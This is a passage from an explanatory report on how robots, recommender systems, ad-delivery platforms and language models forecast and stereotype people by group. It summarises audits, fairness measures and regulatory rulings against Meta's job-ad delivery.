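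The result would be the same even if the census figures were accurate, because the inequality comes from where people live, where the drone starts and the goal it is given. The result may be wrong for a rescue mission, since disaster teams often try to reach the people most at risk first, including many older people.

Brandão and colleagues translate several theories of fairness into rules for planning a route. One is demographic parity, which here requires that

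P(found | group i) = P(found | group j)

for every pair of groups. This is the same as requiring the people found to have the same mix of ages as the city.

They then searched for routes with the best trade-offs between parity and the number of people found. On these routes, 17 to 22 percent of the people found were aged 20 to 24, so someone of that age was only about 1.2 to 1.6 times as likely to be found as anyone else. The route that found the most people even found slightly more than the thorough search around the station, so much of the improvement in parity did not require finding fewer people. Getting still closer to parity did, because older people live farther out and are more spread out. No route achieved exact parity.

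The choice of fairness rule also affects how many people the drone finds. When Brandão and colleagues required it to find equal numbers of men and women, instead of matching the city's actual ratio, it found fewer of both. Parity is also awkward to compute, because standard route planners add up a separate score for each place, but whether the next street makes a route fairer depends on who the drone has already found. When the researchers approximated parity with a sum of local scores, the departure from parity roughly doubled.

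After a real disaster, there may be no reliable data on who lives where. Brandão (2020), in a shorter article also called *Fair navigation planning*, suggests that sharing visits fairly among places could still be worthwhile.

### What researchers have measured

Calls for fairness tests are easier to find than test results. *Humanoid Factors* (2026), for example, argues that humanoid robots in public places need fairness evaluations covering gender, race, age, disability and other attributes, but doesn't report one.

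Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications*, measured a robot's choices in simulation. The robot had to take a confidential document about maternity, holiday or sick leave to one of two human resources officers, whose offices were equally far away. The instructions described one as "Tom, 25 years old, Asian" and the other as "Mary, 55 years old, American". Three OpenAI models, all now old, chose the route over 100 runs and consistently sent the robot to Mary.

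Liu and colleagues suggest that the models took Mary to be more experienced with sensitive matters. If so, the models made a stereotyped forecast of her competence and gave her more work because of it. But the researchers recorded only the models' choices, so this explanation is a guess. When they randomly altered the age, gender and race in the descriptions, the choices became more even, which suggests that these details influenced the models. However, Tom and Mary differ in all three, so we can't tell from the experiment which one mattered most.

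None of these studies measures whether a robot passes closer to one group, waits longer for another or yields to some people more often. In an inexpensive test based on Wagner's costumes, an actor could walk the same path many times with different clothes, wigs and apparent ages while someone measured how much room the robot left. Using the same actor would keep the pace roughly constant, but the test couldn't detect differences that depend on gait.

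Unequal treatment by a robot might also affect how people think about one another. Hitron, Morag and Erel (2023), in *Implications of AI Bias in HRI*, had a simple robot moderate debates in 33 pairs of students, each made up of a man and a woman. The students could speak only when the robot turned toward them. Hitron and colleagues told them that the robot had learned from real debates, but it followed a script. In one version it gave the man 2 minutes and the woman 65 seconds, then declared him the winner. Another version favored the woman in the same way, and a third gave both equal time and declared a tie.

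Each participant then took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words when certain categories share a key. People who associate men with leadership should respond faster when male names share a key with words like "ambitious" than when female names do. This difference averaged 171 milliseconds after the robot favored the man and 73 milliseconds after it favored nobody. It was not significant after the robot favored the woman.

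Of the 44 participants who met a biased robot, 29 described it as objective, and only four attributed its behavior to bias. All four had seen it favor the woman.

The evidence for an effect on stereotypes is fairly weak. Each version had only 22 participants, and the comparisons with the neutral robot were barely significant (p = 0.04 and 0.05). Nobody took the test before the debate, so the groups may have differed from the start. The experiment also can't show whether any effect lasted beyond that day. The robot made no forecasts and stayed on a table. Giving one person almost twice as much time to speak is also much more blatant than leaving someone an extra 20 centimeters in a corridor, so the extra space may affect bystanders less or not at all.

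## Do recommender systems treat users as typical of their group?

Recommender systems forecast people's tastes instead of their movements. Some early ones relied on stereotypes that their designers wrote out explicitly. Modern ones usually learn from ratings or clicks and may never see a user's gender or age, but they can still push unusual users toward the tastes of a group.

### A librarian with written stereotypes

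*User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) describes Grundy, a program that recommended novels the way a librarian might for a stranger. When a new user typed the name John, Grundy activated a stereotype called MAN, which described him as tolerating violence and suffering, liking suspense and fast plots, and disliking romance.

Users also gave Grundy a few words about themselves, which could activate other stereotypes. One woman said she was a feminist and an intellectual. Neither the feminist nor the intellectual stereotype included a value for tolerance of violence, so Grundy used the value from WOMAN, which her name had activated, and gave her the lowest possible score.

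Each assumption had a confidence rating, and when stereotypes gave different values for a numerical trait, Grundy took an average weighted by confidence. If one stereotype gave a user's interest in romance as −4 with a confidence of 400, and another gave it as 3 with a confidence of 600, the average would be (−4 × 400 + 3 × 600)/1000 = 0.2. Grundy then picked one of the user's distinctive traits at random, collected books that suited it, and recommended the book that best matched the whole profile.

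Rich tested Grundy on 23 people. They thought they might like 102 of the 141 books it chose using their profiles (72 percent), but only 54 of 114 chosen at random (47 percent). The profiles clearly helped, but they included what people had said about themselves, so we can't tell whether the gender stereotypes helped. Grundy also described the books it chose from profiles by the features most likely to appeal to the user, and the random books by random features, which may explain part of the gap.

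Grundy could revise its stereotypes. During the experiment, the values for suspense and fast plots in the MAN stereotype fell considerably, because the men who used the program were mostly intellectuals who also liked calmer books. This corrected the group average, but Grundy still applied it to each new man. Rich noted that early assumptions had more influence than later ones, because they affected which questions and books came next.

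### How ratings can replace labels

Stereotypes like Grundy's take a lot of work because someone usually has to classify the books by hand (*Towards Effective Research-Paper Recommender Systems and User Modeling based on Mind Maps*, 2017). Collaborative filtering avoids this by predicting what a user will like from other users' ratings, so it needs no group labels or item descriptions.

Suppose Rosa likes action films and romances equally. A neighborhood model finds the ten users whose ratings are most similar to hers. Action fans are more common on the site, so seven of the ten watch mostly action films and three watch mostly romances. The model scores each film by the share of these neighbors who liked it. Six of them liked a typical action film, so it scores 0.6, and four liked a typical romance, so it scores 0.4. The planner here only sorts films by score, so it fills Rosa's list with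 action films.

Sorting magnifies a modest difference in the forecasts, as the cut-off did in Ashurst and colleagues' hiring example. The model's input doesn't include Rosa's gender, but if most users are men who prefer action, and women's tastes are more mixed, this error will affect women more often.

Another common method, matrix factorization, learns a short list of numbers, called a vector, for every user and every film. To predict a rating, it multiplies the user's numbers by the film's matching numbers and adds up the results. In a model with only one number for each user and film, action films might have 1 and romances −1, because people who like one genre tend to dislike the other. A user with 0.8 would get a score of 0.8 for action films and −0.8 for romances. No user number gives both genres a high score, so the model can't represent Rosa.

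Real models use many more numbers, but the problem can remain. In *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems*, Guo, Krauth and colleagues (2021) prove that even if a model can recommend every item to at least one user, there may be combinations of items it can't recommend to any user. They also simulated 20,000 users, a fifth of them in a minority group. Minority users liked two topics equally, one that nobody else liked and one of the majority's topics. More than 99 percent of the trained model's top two recommendations for these users came from the minority topic, though their true tastes implied about 45 percent.

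Rosa's neighbors shifted her forecast toward the majority's tastes, but this model treated minority users as if they shared no interests with anyone else. Its forecasts were wrong about the group as a whole, because every member liked both topics. Guo and colleagues could tell only because they had created the users and so knew their tastes.

They propose giving each user several vectors and scoring each item by the vector that fits it best. If Rosa had the vectors 0.8 and −0.8, both genres would score 0.8 for her. They prove that if each user has at least as many vectors as the list has places, the model can recommend any combination of items that it can recommend individually. But their main experiments train only the usual single-vector model, so they don't show how well a system would learn the extra vectors from real ratings.

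### The same ratings, different lists

Bias disparity compares a group's ratings with its recommendations. For a given group and category, such as women and action films, it is

bias disparity = (share of recommendations − share of ratings) ÷ share of ratings

If action films make up 50 percent of women's ratings and 60 percent of their recommendations, the bias disparity is (0.6 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.2. A positive value means the system amplifies the group's preference for the category, and a negative value means the system dampens that preference. The measure can miss errors that cancel out within a group. If half of the women watch only action films and the other half only romances, a system that gives every woman an even mixture has a bias disparity of zero, even though half of each woman's recommendations are in a genre she doesn't watch.

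Lin, Mobasher and colleagues (2019), in *Crank up the volume*, used this measure to compare eight algorithms on ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. In one experiment, they kept only action films and romances, and only users with at least 90 ratings, which left 981 men and 278 women. Action films made up 72 percent of the men's ratings and 50 percent of the women's. The table gives the results for five of the algorithms. The last column is nDCG, a score from 0 to 1. The researchers hid some films that users had rated from the algorithm, and the score is higher when those films appear near the top of the user's list.

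| Algorithm | Type | Share of action films in recommendations, compared with ratings | Ranking quality (nDCG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UserKNN | Neighborhood | Higher for men and women | 0.572 |
| ItemKNN | Neighborhood | Higher for men and women | 0.524 |
| WRMF | Matrix factorization | Slightly higher for men, slightly lower for women | 0.507 |
| BiasedMF | Matrix factorization | Much lower for men, about the same for women | 0.200 |
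| SVD++ | Matrix factorization | Similar to BiasedMF | 0.167 |

The neighborhood models amplified men's preference for action and also favored action in their recommendations to women, whose own ratings showed no such preference. They treated women as typical users of the site, most of whom were men, rather than as typical women. WRMF came closer to treating people as typical of their own gender, since it slightly widened the difference between men and women.

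BiasedMF and SVD++ dampened the preference for action, and Lin and colleagues consider this fairer to women. But both ranked films much worse than a list of the most popular films, which scored 0.480. About 52 percent of the films in the experiment were action films, so a random list would also have been close to an even mixture. The lists may therefore have been balanced more because the forecasts were poor than because they were fair. Both algorithms also recommended a mixture to ten men who had rated no romances and probably didn't want one.

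All the algorithms were trained on the same ratings, so the differences must come from how they generalize. A neighborhood model predicts a user's ratings from those of similar users, and a large group supplies more of them. The behavior of a matrix factorization model depends heavily on what it is trained to predict. BiasedMF and SVD++ learn to predict how many stars a user would give a film, so an obscure film with a few enthusiastic ratings can rank highly. WRMF was designed to predict which films people choose. This may explain why the three behaved so differently, but Lin and colleagues leave the question to further research.

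A second experiment used crime and science fiction films, for which men and women had similar tastes. The neighborhood models again amplified the more popular genre, but about equally for men and women. An algorithm that exaggerates the majority's taste may therefore treat groups alike in one category and differently in another.

The algorithms may also rank differently on other data. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier study of book recommendations in which matrix factorization strengthened existing biases more than neighborhood methods did. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) also found large differences between algorithms in how often they recommended films with content warnings, but it did not compare groups of users.

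### Separating bias from stereotype

Ahn and Lin (2023), in *Break Out of a Pigeonhole*, measure errors for individuals as well as groups. They compare the mix of genres among the films a user liked, p, with the mix in the user's recommendations, q. Miscalibration is the mismatch between the two:

miscalibration = sum over all genres of p × ln(p ÷ q)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the mix of genres a user likes and the mix recommended to them is zero when the two mixes are identical. If Rosa likes action and romance equally but 80 percent of her recommendations are action films and the rest are romances, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22.

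Bias applies the same formula to the average mix that users like and the average mix they receive. Stereotype measures how much less varied the recommendations are than the tastes:

stereotype = 1 − (average distance of users' recommendations from the average recommendation) ÷ (average distance of users' tastes from the average taste)

Suppose action films make up 80 percent of what one viewer likes and 20 percent of what another likes. If both get recommendation lists with 50 percent action films, the bias is zero because the average hasn't changed, but the stereotype score is 1, the maximum. If their lists have 90 and 30 percent instead, there is bias because the average has risen, but the stereotype score is close to zero because the lists differ about as much as the viewers' tastes do.

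"Stereotype" here means a pull toward the average of all users, whatever group they belong to. A woman on a site used mostly by men could get a high score because the system treats her like a typical man.

Ahn and Lin tested five algorithms on MovieLens, using 5,180 users and 18 genres. UserKNN had by far the highest stereotype score, 0.47, and it pulled 93.5 percent of users toward the average. NeuMF, a neural network, did this to 44.2 percent. But UserKNN also had the lowest miscalibration. One likely reason is that the miscalibration formula heavily penalizes leaving out a genre the user likes, and a list with a little of every genre avoids this penalty. For example, if a genre makes up 5 percent of a user's taste but only 0.1 percent of their list, it adds 0.05 × ln(50), or about 0.20, to the miscalibration score, which is almost as much as Rosa's whole score.

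Women and older users had higher miscalibration than men and younger users on average, and higher bias under every algorithm. Older users also had higher stereotype scores under every algorithm, but the gender difference depended on the algorithm. The most stereotyped users had unusual and narrow tastes, and their recommendation lists were more varied than they seemed to want.

Some of this pull may be justified. Someone who has rated only 20 films highly may look more unusual than they are, and Aigner and Cain's formula would also move the forecast for such a person toward an average. The stereotype score doesn't adjust for this.

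### Repeating the unusual users

Ahn and Lin suspected that the algorithms served unusual users badly because the training data contained too few of them. They therefore sampled the ratings of stereotyped users more than once, some groups more often than others, and retrained the algorithms.

| Algorithm | Stereotype, before and after | Miscalibration, before and after | nDCG, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
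| UserKNN | 0.471 → 0.467 | 2.79 → 2.81 | 0.239 → 0.251 |
| ItemKNN | 0.215 → 0.237 | 3.87 → 3.86 | 0.275 → 0.277 |
| BPR | 0.164 → 0.160 | 4.69 → 4.82 | 0.260 → 0.260 |
| WRMF | 0.071 → 0.102 | 4.79 → 4.76 | 0.325 → 0.326 |
| NeuMF | 0.116 → 0.062 | 4.42 → 5.37 | 0.289 → 0.261 |

Ahn and Lin describe the method as effective, but the stereotype score fell substantially for only one of the five algorithms, NeuMF, which then ranked films worse. The score rose for two of the others and hardly changed for the remaining two. Miscalibration and the stereotype score always moved in opposite directions. Ahn and Lin tried several amounts of repetition and reported the best result for each algorithm, so the smallest gains in ranking quality could easily be due to chance. They also don't report whether the gaps for women and older users shrank.

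### How stereotypical are the ratings?

A recommender could produce stereotypical lists just because its users have stereotypical tastes. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems*, asked 630 people how much they liked each of 21 genres. Men were more likely to favor action, adventure, comedy, crime, horror and war films, and women to favor animation, drama, family films and romance. Roy and colleagues call these preferences stereotypes, although they measured people's own tastes, not their beliefs about what men and women like.

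They then checked whether users of two film sites had rated more films from the genres listed for their own gender than from those listed for the other. The ratings matched the stereotype for 74.5 percent of users on MovieLens and 72.5 percent on Yahoo! Movie.

These figures, though high, are weak evidence of how stereotypical either group was, because the results don't separate men from women. About 72 percent of the MovieLens users and 71 percent of the Yahoo! users were men, so the match would have been 72 and 71 percent if every user, male or female, had rated more films from the men's list. That could easily be close to what happened, because the men's list has six genres, including comedy, and the women's has four.

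The study also found that a program could predict a user's gender fairly well from MovieLens ratings alone, with an AUC of 0.86. Given a random man and a random woman, it would rate the man as more likely to be male about 86 percent of the time. On Yahoo! Movie, the AUC was 0.81. Ratings are a strong proxy for gender, but the study examined only the ratings, so it doesn't show how a recommender uses the proxy.

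Men's and women's tastes differ, but people may overestimate the difference. Ahn and Lin cite a 2017 study by Wühr and colleagues, which found that people exaggerated the differences between men's and women's taste in films. Bordalo and colleagues' model predicts this pattern.

### Good personalization or stereotyping?

Men's and women's recommendations can reasonably differ. People generally use these systems to get lists that suit them, and Grundy's users preferred its choices to random ones. If action films make up 72 percent of men's viewing and 50 percent of women's, giving everyone the same share would serve many people worse. Even amplifying the difference can be harmless if users enjoy the result.

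A recommender that sees only ratings can treat a man and a woman unequally only if they would like the same things but their histories differ in a way related to gender. A good test would therefore keep people's relevant behavior the same and vary only the part of their history that acts as a proxy for gender.

*Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing whether a recommender system treats users as typical of their group. The study used 160 automated accounts, half with viewing habits typical of men (cars, sports and gaming) and half with habits typical of women (how-to, style and personal videos). Every account chose news and politics for 20 percent of its clicks. The two groups still got political videos that differed significantly in topic, ideology and the political figures and organizations featured. A simple collaborative filtering model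 reproduced the difference, so YouTube would not need a gender label to produce it.

The audit measured recommendations, not the forecasts behind them. It also can't show whether the recommendations were wrong, because its automated accounts have no political tastes. Perhaps people who watch gaming videos do prefer different political videos from people who watch style videos, and YouTube had correctly learned this. Even so, a person's other viewing habits should affect the recommendations less as they watch more political videos.

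A platform could test its forecasts by showing some items at random. Suppose it predicts that 60 percent of women and 30 percent of men would enjoy a romance film. It could show the film to random samples of both groups and ask whether they enjoyed it. If 60 percent of the women and 30 percent of the men did, the forecasts were accurate on average. If the figures were 48 and 42 percent, the system had predicted a gap of 30 percentage points when the actual gap was 6. Ordinary clicks aren't enough to test the forecasts, because people rarely click on films the system doesn't show them, and the system is then trained on the clicks it gets.

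The platform should also look separately at women whose histories differ from most women's, since accurate averages can hide errors about individuals. If a woman rates ten war films highly and still gets mostly romances, the system is giving her group too much weight, even if its predictions are accurate for women in general.

Recommendations also affect the people whose work appears in them. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, found that language models selecting social media posts favored some groups of authors even when the models saw only the text. A reader could be happy with a list that gives some authors too little attention, so user satisfaction alone does not show that a recommender treats everyone fairly.

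## Why do job ads reach groups unequally when advertisers target everyone?

Social media platforms choose ads much as they choose posts, by forecasting what each user will click on, but advertisers also bid for the space. An employer can ask Facebook to show a job ad to every adult in a city and find that nearly everyone who saw it was a man.

### How an ad auction works

The advertiser writes the ad, chooses a target audience and sets a budget. Whenever the platform has a space to fill on someone's screen, it runs an auction among the ads that target that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula used by Meta, Facebook's owner:

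total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is a forecast of how likely this user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. The formula is the objective, and the auction acts as the planner by picking the ad with the highest total value. Meta usually sets the bids itself, within the advertiser's budget.

Suppose two advertisers, one hiring mechanics and the other hiring nursery teachers, each bid $1 per click to reach the same 10,000 men and 10,000 women, and their ads have equal quality scores. The platform forecasts that a man has a 2.2 percent chance of clicking the mechanic ad and a 1.8 percent chance of clicking the nursery ad, and the reverse for a woman. Excluding quality scores, the mechanic ad is worth 2.2 cents when shown to a man and the nursery ad is worth 1.8 cents, so the platform shows the mechanic ad to every man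 and the nursery ad to every woman.

These forecasts could be perfectly accurate on average. If everyone saw the mechanic ad, 220 men and 180 women would click on it, so women make up 45 percent of those interested, yet none of them see it. In a real auction, the split would be less extreme because forecasts vary from person to person and many other ads compete. But picking a single winner can still magnify a small difference in the forecasts.

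### Invisible pictures

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent over $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads to test whether this happens in practice. In their main comparisons, the ads ran at the same time with the same budget and targeting, so only the content differed. The audience for a bodybuilding ad was more than 75 percent men, while the audience for a cosmetics ad was more than 90 percent women.

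The researchers then removed parts of these ads and added them back. With a blank image and no text, the bodybuilding audience was 48 percent men and the cosmetics audience 40 percent, a gap that presumably remained because the ads still linked to different websites. Adding text or a headline made little difference, but adding the picture restored most of the skew. In another test, they swapped the pictures after the ads had run for six and a half hours. Within an hour, the audiences had almost reversed, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

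This suggested that Facebook was classifying the pictures itself and not just waiting to see who clicked. To check, Ali and colleagues made pictures 98 percent transparent, so people saw a white square but the file still contained the picture. When the ads targeted all US users, men made up about 60 percent of the audience for stereotypically masculine pictures and about 45 percent for feminine ones, whether or not people could see the pictures. Users can't react differently to pictures they can't see, so the difference almost certainly came from an automated forecast of who would be interested. Outsiders can rarely observe such a forecast more directly than this.

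### When some people cost more to reach

An ad's audience can also be skewed when the forecasts are the same for everyone. Suppose other advertisers bid more to reach women, so winning an ad auction costs 3 cents for a female viewer and 2 cents for a male viewer. A job ad worth 2.5 cents per viewer, male or female, will reach only men.

Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker's ads for science and technology careers reached more men than women, even though women were more likely to click. They suspected that the cost of reaching women was the reason. Ali and colleagues tested this by running the same ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was more than 55 percent men at very low budgets and less than 45 percent men at high ones. Women were apparently more expensive to reach, and a larger budget let the ad win more of the auctions for them.

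Correcting the platform's forecasts would not remove this effect. But prices can't explain most of the difference between two job ads that run at the same time with the same budget and audience, because both face the same competition. Prices could still contribute a little, since an ad that appeals less to everybody will lose more of the expensive auctions. But in the budget experiment, the share of men changed by only about 10 percentage points, and the job ads differed by far more.

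### Ads for jobs and homes

Facebook reports the gender and location of an ad's audience but not its race. To infer race, Ali and colleagues used voter records from North Carolina, which list it. They built an audience of white voters from some parts of the state, including Raleigh, and Black voters from other parts, including Charlotte. If Facebook reported that someone in Raleigh had seen the ad, the researchers counted that person as white. About 10 percent of viewers were outside the chosen areas, so the researchers couldn't classify them.

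Researchers advertised eleven kinds of job, using five pictures for each. Four pictures showed people of different races and genders, and one showed nobody. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 percent men and 72 percent white. The audience was 85 percent women for supermarket cashier ads and 75 percent Black for taxi driver ads.

For housing, the researchers ran each ad twice, switching which areas had the white voters and which had the Black voters, so that local demand for certain homes wouldn't look like a racial difference. The estimated share of Black users ranged from 51 percent for cheap houses for sale to 73 percent for luxury rentals. An unrelated ad that linked to Google reached an audience similar to the one for luxury rentals. The ads for cheap houses were the unusual ones because they went to white users more often than the unrelated ad did, which is hard to explain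 with a simple stereotype about which group can afford which homes.

These tests measured who saw the ads, but not whether the forecasts were right. Men may be more likely to click on an ad for lumber jobs, and more of them may have relevant experience.

### Similar jobs at different companies

US employment law allows employers to prefer people with qualifications that a job truly requires, so a platform could argue that the unequal audiences for its job ads merely reflect who is qualified. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) tested this argument by pairing ads for jobs that require similar skills but employ different proportions of women.

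| Job | Employer with fewer women | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2 percent of drivers) | Instacart (over 50 percent of drivers) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19 percent of all employees) | Netflix (35 percent of technical staff) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (18 percent at car dealerships generally) | Reeds Jewelers (62 percent at jewelry stores generally) |

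Someone who can deliver pizza can generally deliver groceries, so if a platform considered only qualifications, the Domino's and Instacart ads should reach the same mix of men and women. The researchers ran both ads in each pair at the same time, with neutral pictures and the same audience of North Carolina voters, and tested each pair three times on each platform.

On Facebook, ads for the employer with more women reached a significantly higher proportion of women in all nine tests. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine tests found no significant difference, and the ninth found a barely significant one in the opposite direction. Even if LinkedIn treated all the ads alike, nine tests would have about a 37 percent chance of producing at least one such result.

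The evidence that LinkedIn delivers job ads evenly is weaker than the evidence that Facebook skews them. LinkedIn does not report gender, so the researchers inferred it from the user's county, and LinkedIn withheld the county for about a third or more of the people in the runs they describe. In one run, among the people they could classify, women made up 49 percent of the audience for the Domino's ad and 54 percent for the Instacart ad. This gap could easily be due to chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a real gap of that size.

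In the main tests, the researchers asked each platform to find people likely to respond to the ad. Facebook could blame the skew on this choice by the advertiser, so the researchers ran the ads again and asked Facebook to show them to as many people as possible. The gaps shrank but were still significant in seven of the nine tests, so the advertiser's choice of goal explains at most some of the skew.

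Differences in qualifications probably don't explain the study's results, but the study doesn't rule out a real difference in interest. Women might be more likely to click on Instacart's ad than on Domino's, perhaps because they know women who work for Instacart. Meta could check its forecasts by showing the ads to random samples of men and women, as a film platform could, but an ordinary advertiser sees only the results of the auctions.

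### A settlement that changes the bids

Ali and colleagues report that when the US housing department sued Facebook in 2019, the company said there was "no evidence" that its delivery system caused discrimination. Meta settled with the Justice Department in June 2022. It agreed to change how it delivers housing ads and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, which the Justice Department describes as the maximum available at the time.

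The government alleged in its complaint that Meta used information about sex and race "to predict which advertisement is most relevant to which user", according to Audacy's *Meta changes ad algorithm system as part of DOJ settlement*. The government treated these predictions as part of how the discrimination happened. The case settled without a court ruling on whether accurate forecasts would be a defense.

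Meta's new Variance Reduction System compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it. For gender, the variance is

variance = ½ × (difference in the share of men + difference in the share of women)

The shares are measured in ad views rather than people. Suppose men account for half of all ad views in an ad's target audience over the past month, but 70 percent of this ad's views. The variance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, so a fifth of the ad's views would have to move from men to women for the shares to match. The calculation for race uses four groups, and Meta estimates each user's race from their surname and zip code.

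When the variance is too high, the system raises or lowers the ad's bids for some users. In the invented auction, multiplying the mechanic ad's bid for women by 1.25 would raise its value from 1.8 cents to 2.25, enough to beat the nursery ad at 2.2, without changing the forecast. The model that chooses these adjustments doesn't receive a user's gender or race, but the numerical summary it receives of the user presumably contains proxies for both.

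Meta must keep gender variance below 10 percent for 91.7 percent of housing ads with at least 1,000 views, and race variance below 10 percent for 81 percent of them. These targets apply whether or not the forecasts are accurate, so Meta can't meet them by showing that men and women want different homes.

### Does the system work?

Imana, Shen and colleagues ran what they describe as the first independent test of the system on real ads. They bought each ad twice and turned the system on for one copy by labelling it as a housing ad. Real housing ads must carry the label, so the researchers advertised other things, such as golf, a hair product and universities.

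In all 18 tests of race, the variance was above 10 percent without the system and below 10 percent with it. Gender variance was usually small even without the system. The researchers couldn't see the mix Meta was aiming for, so they estimated it from the average audience of the ads that used the system. This probably makes the system look somewhat more accurate than it is, but it seems unlikely to explain such a consistent improvement.

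The system that brought this improvement also reduced the number of people ads reached by about 10 percent on average for the same budget, and raised the cost of reaching a thousand people by 12 percent. In four of six tests of the hair product ad, both groups being compared saw it less. Some of this loss seems avoidable. When the researchers divided a $20 budget equally among separate campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, they usually reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. Most advertisers don't know the race of their audience, but Meta could split the budget for them using the estimates it already makes.

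The settlement's targets also have loopholes. They count views rather than people, so an ad that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times counts as balanced. They also give every ad above the minimum size equal weight. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19 percent received 79 percent of the views. If housing ads are similar, Meta could meet the race target while leaving most views uncorrected, although the audit did not find that it does this.

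The settlement covers only housing, but Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where it seems to do much less. Without the system, the audience for the hair product ad was 60 to 65 percent Black. With it, the audience was 43 to 44 percent Black when the ad was labelled as housing, and 55 to 60 percent Black when it was labelled as a job or credit ad. This comparison is far from conclusive because it used only one ad, which wasn't a real job ad. But it gives little reason to think the settlement has solved the problem for jobs.

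### Rulings in the Netherlands and France

European regulators have dealt with job ads under the law on indirect discrimination, which resembles the American idea of disparate impact. Their evidence came largely from Global Witness, a campaign group that paid to run real job ads on Facebook. A lawyer for one of the complainants explained in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026) that the ads came from the job site Indeed and had neutral words and pictures. In Global Witness's British test, 96 percent of the people who saw an ad for mechanics were men, and 95 percent of those who saw one for nursery nurses were women.

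The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that Meta had discriminated by gender in showing job ads to Dutch users. Meta acknowledged that gender data could be part of the algorithm, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. The algorithm also learns from what users click on. The Institute saw this as a reason for Meta to monitor it, because learning from clicks can give the algorithm a biased picture of a user and reinforce stereotypes.

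Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm, explains that the Global Witness results created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to refute. The complainants did not have to prove that any forecast was wrong. The Institute held that Meta must investigate how far its algorithm stereotypes people and counteract that stereotyping.

France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion on October 10, 2025. It found that Meta's system treats users differently because of their gender and recommended measures to make job ads non-discriminatory, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that Meta rejected the ruling the following month. Because the French finding also concerns how the system treats users, not whether it predicts their clicks correctly,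 better forecasts alone might not satisfy either regulator.

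## Do language models stereotype the people they anticipate?

Ad platforms use long records of clicks to forecast what users will do. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, can make a forecast from a one-line description of a person, or even a name. Such a model learns from enormous amounts of text, including what people have written about groups other than their own.

People use language models to anticipate others in at least three ways. A market researcher can ask a model to answer a survey as if it were a 45-year-old Republican. A user can ask a chatbot to recommend a film, and the chatbot has to guess what that user would enjoy. Someone buying a used bicycle can ask how much to offer the seller, which depends on what the seller is likely to accept. In the survey, the forecast is the output, so researchers can compare it with real answers. In the other two cases, the model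 usually gives its advice without stating the forecast behind it. If the advice differs by group, the cause could be either the model's forecasts or its objective.

### Simulated survey answers

Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real American survey respondents and had the models answer as those people. One survey had 622 respondents and 14 questions on issues such as climate and taxes, each with a seven-point scale. The table shows the models' results on that survey as multiples of the human figures, so 1 would be a perfect match.

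| Model | Gap between Democrats and Republicans | Spread within each party | Share of variation explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.84 | 0.91 | 3.18 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 1.76 | 0.56 | 4.30 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 2.23 | 0.41 | 7.56 |

All three models exaggerated the difference between the parties and made the members of each party too similar, and these errors compound. Suppose the two parties are the same size, their average answers are 1 point apart, and answers within each party have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Party then explains 0.5²/(0.5² + 1.5²), or 10 percent, of the variation in answers. With GPT-6.1-Sol's errors, the gap would be 2.23 points and the standard deviation about 0.62, so party would explain about 77 percent. The wider gap alone would raise the share to 36 percent, and the narrower spread alone would raise it to 40 percent.

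Most people form their opinions issue by issue, and consistent partisans are a politically engaged minority. The models simulated respondents as though nearly everyone belonged to that minority. Across three surveys, simulated opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real ones.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found similar exaggeration in four other models, using an American survey and a survey of values in 63 countries. In the most extreme example, political leaning explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent of the variation in the simulated answers. The larger models stereotyped people at least as much as the smallest one. Chen and colleagues also compared the models with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. None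 of the models predicted individuals' answers better than the table, and on the international survey the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate.

### Whose view of the group?

An earlier experiment compared language models' answers with what outsiders think a group would say. In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) collected written answers from 3,200 people, covering 16 identities. Some people answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Wang and colleagues then prompted four models, including GPT-4, to answer as members of each group.

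One question asked what it is like to belong to the group. For people with impaired vision, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 18 of 24 comparisons (six measures of similarity for each of four models). The same was true in 16 of 24 comparisons for non-binary people and 23 of 24 for White people. When asked about immigration, one model playing a person with impaired vision mentioned being unable to see the border, as if blindness would dominate that person's politics.

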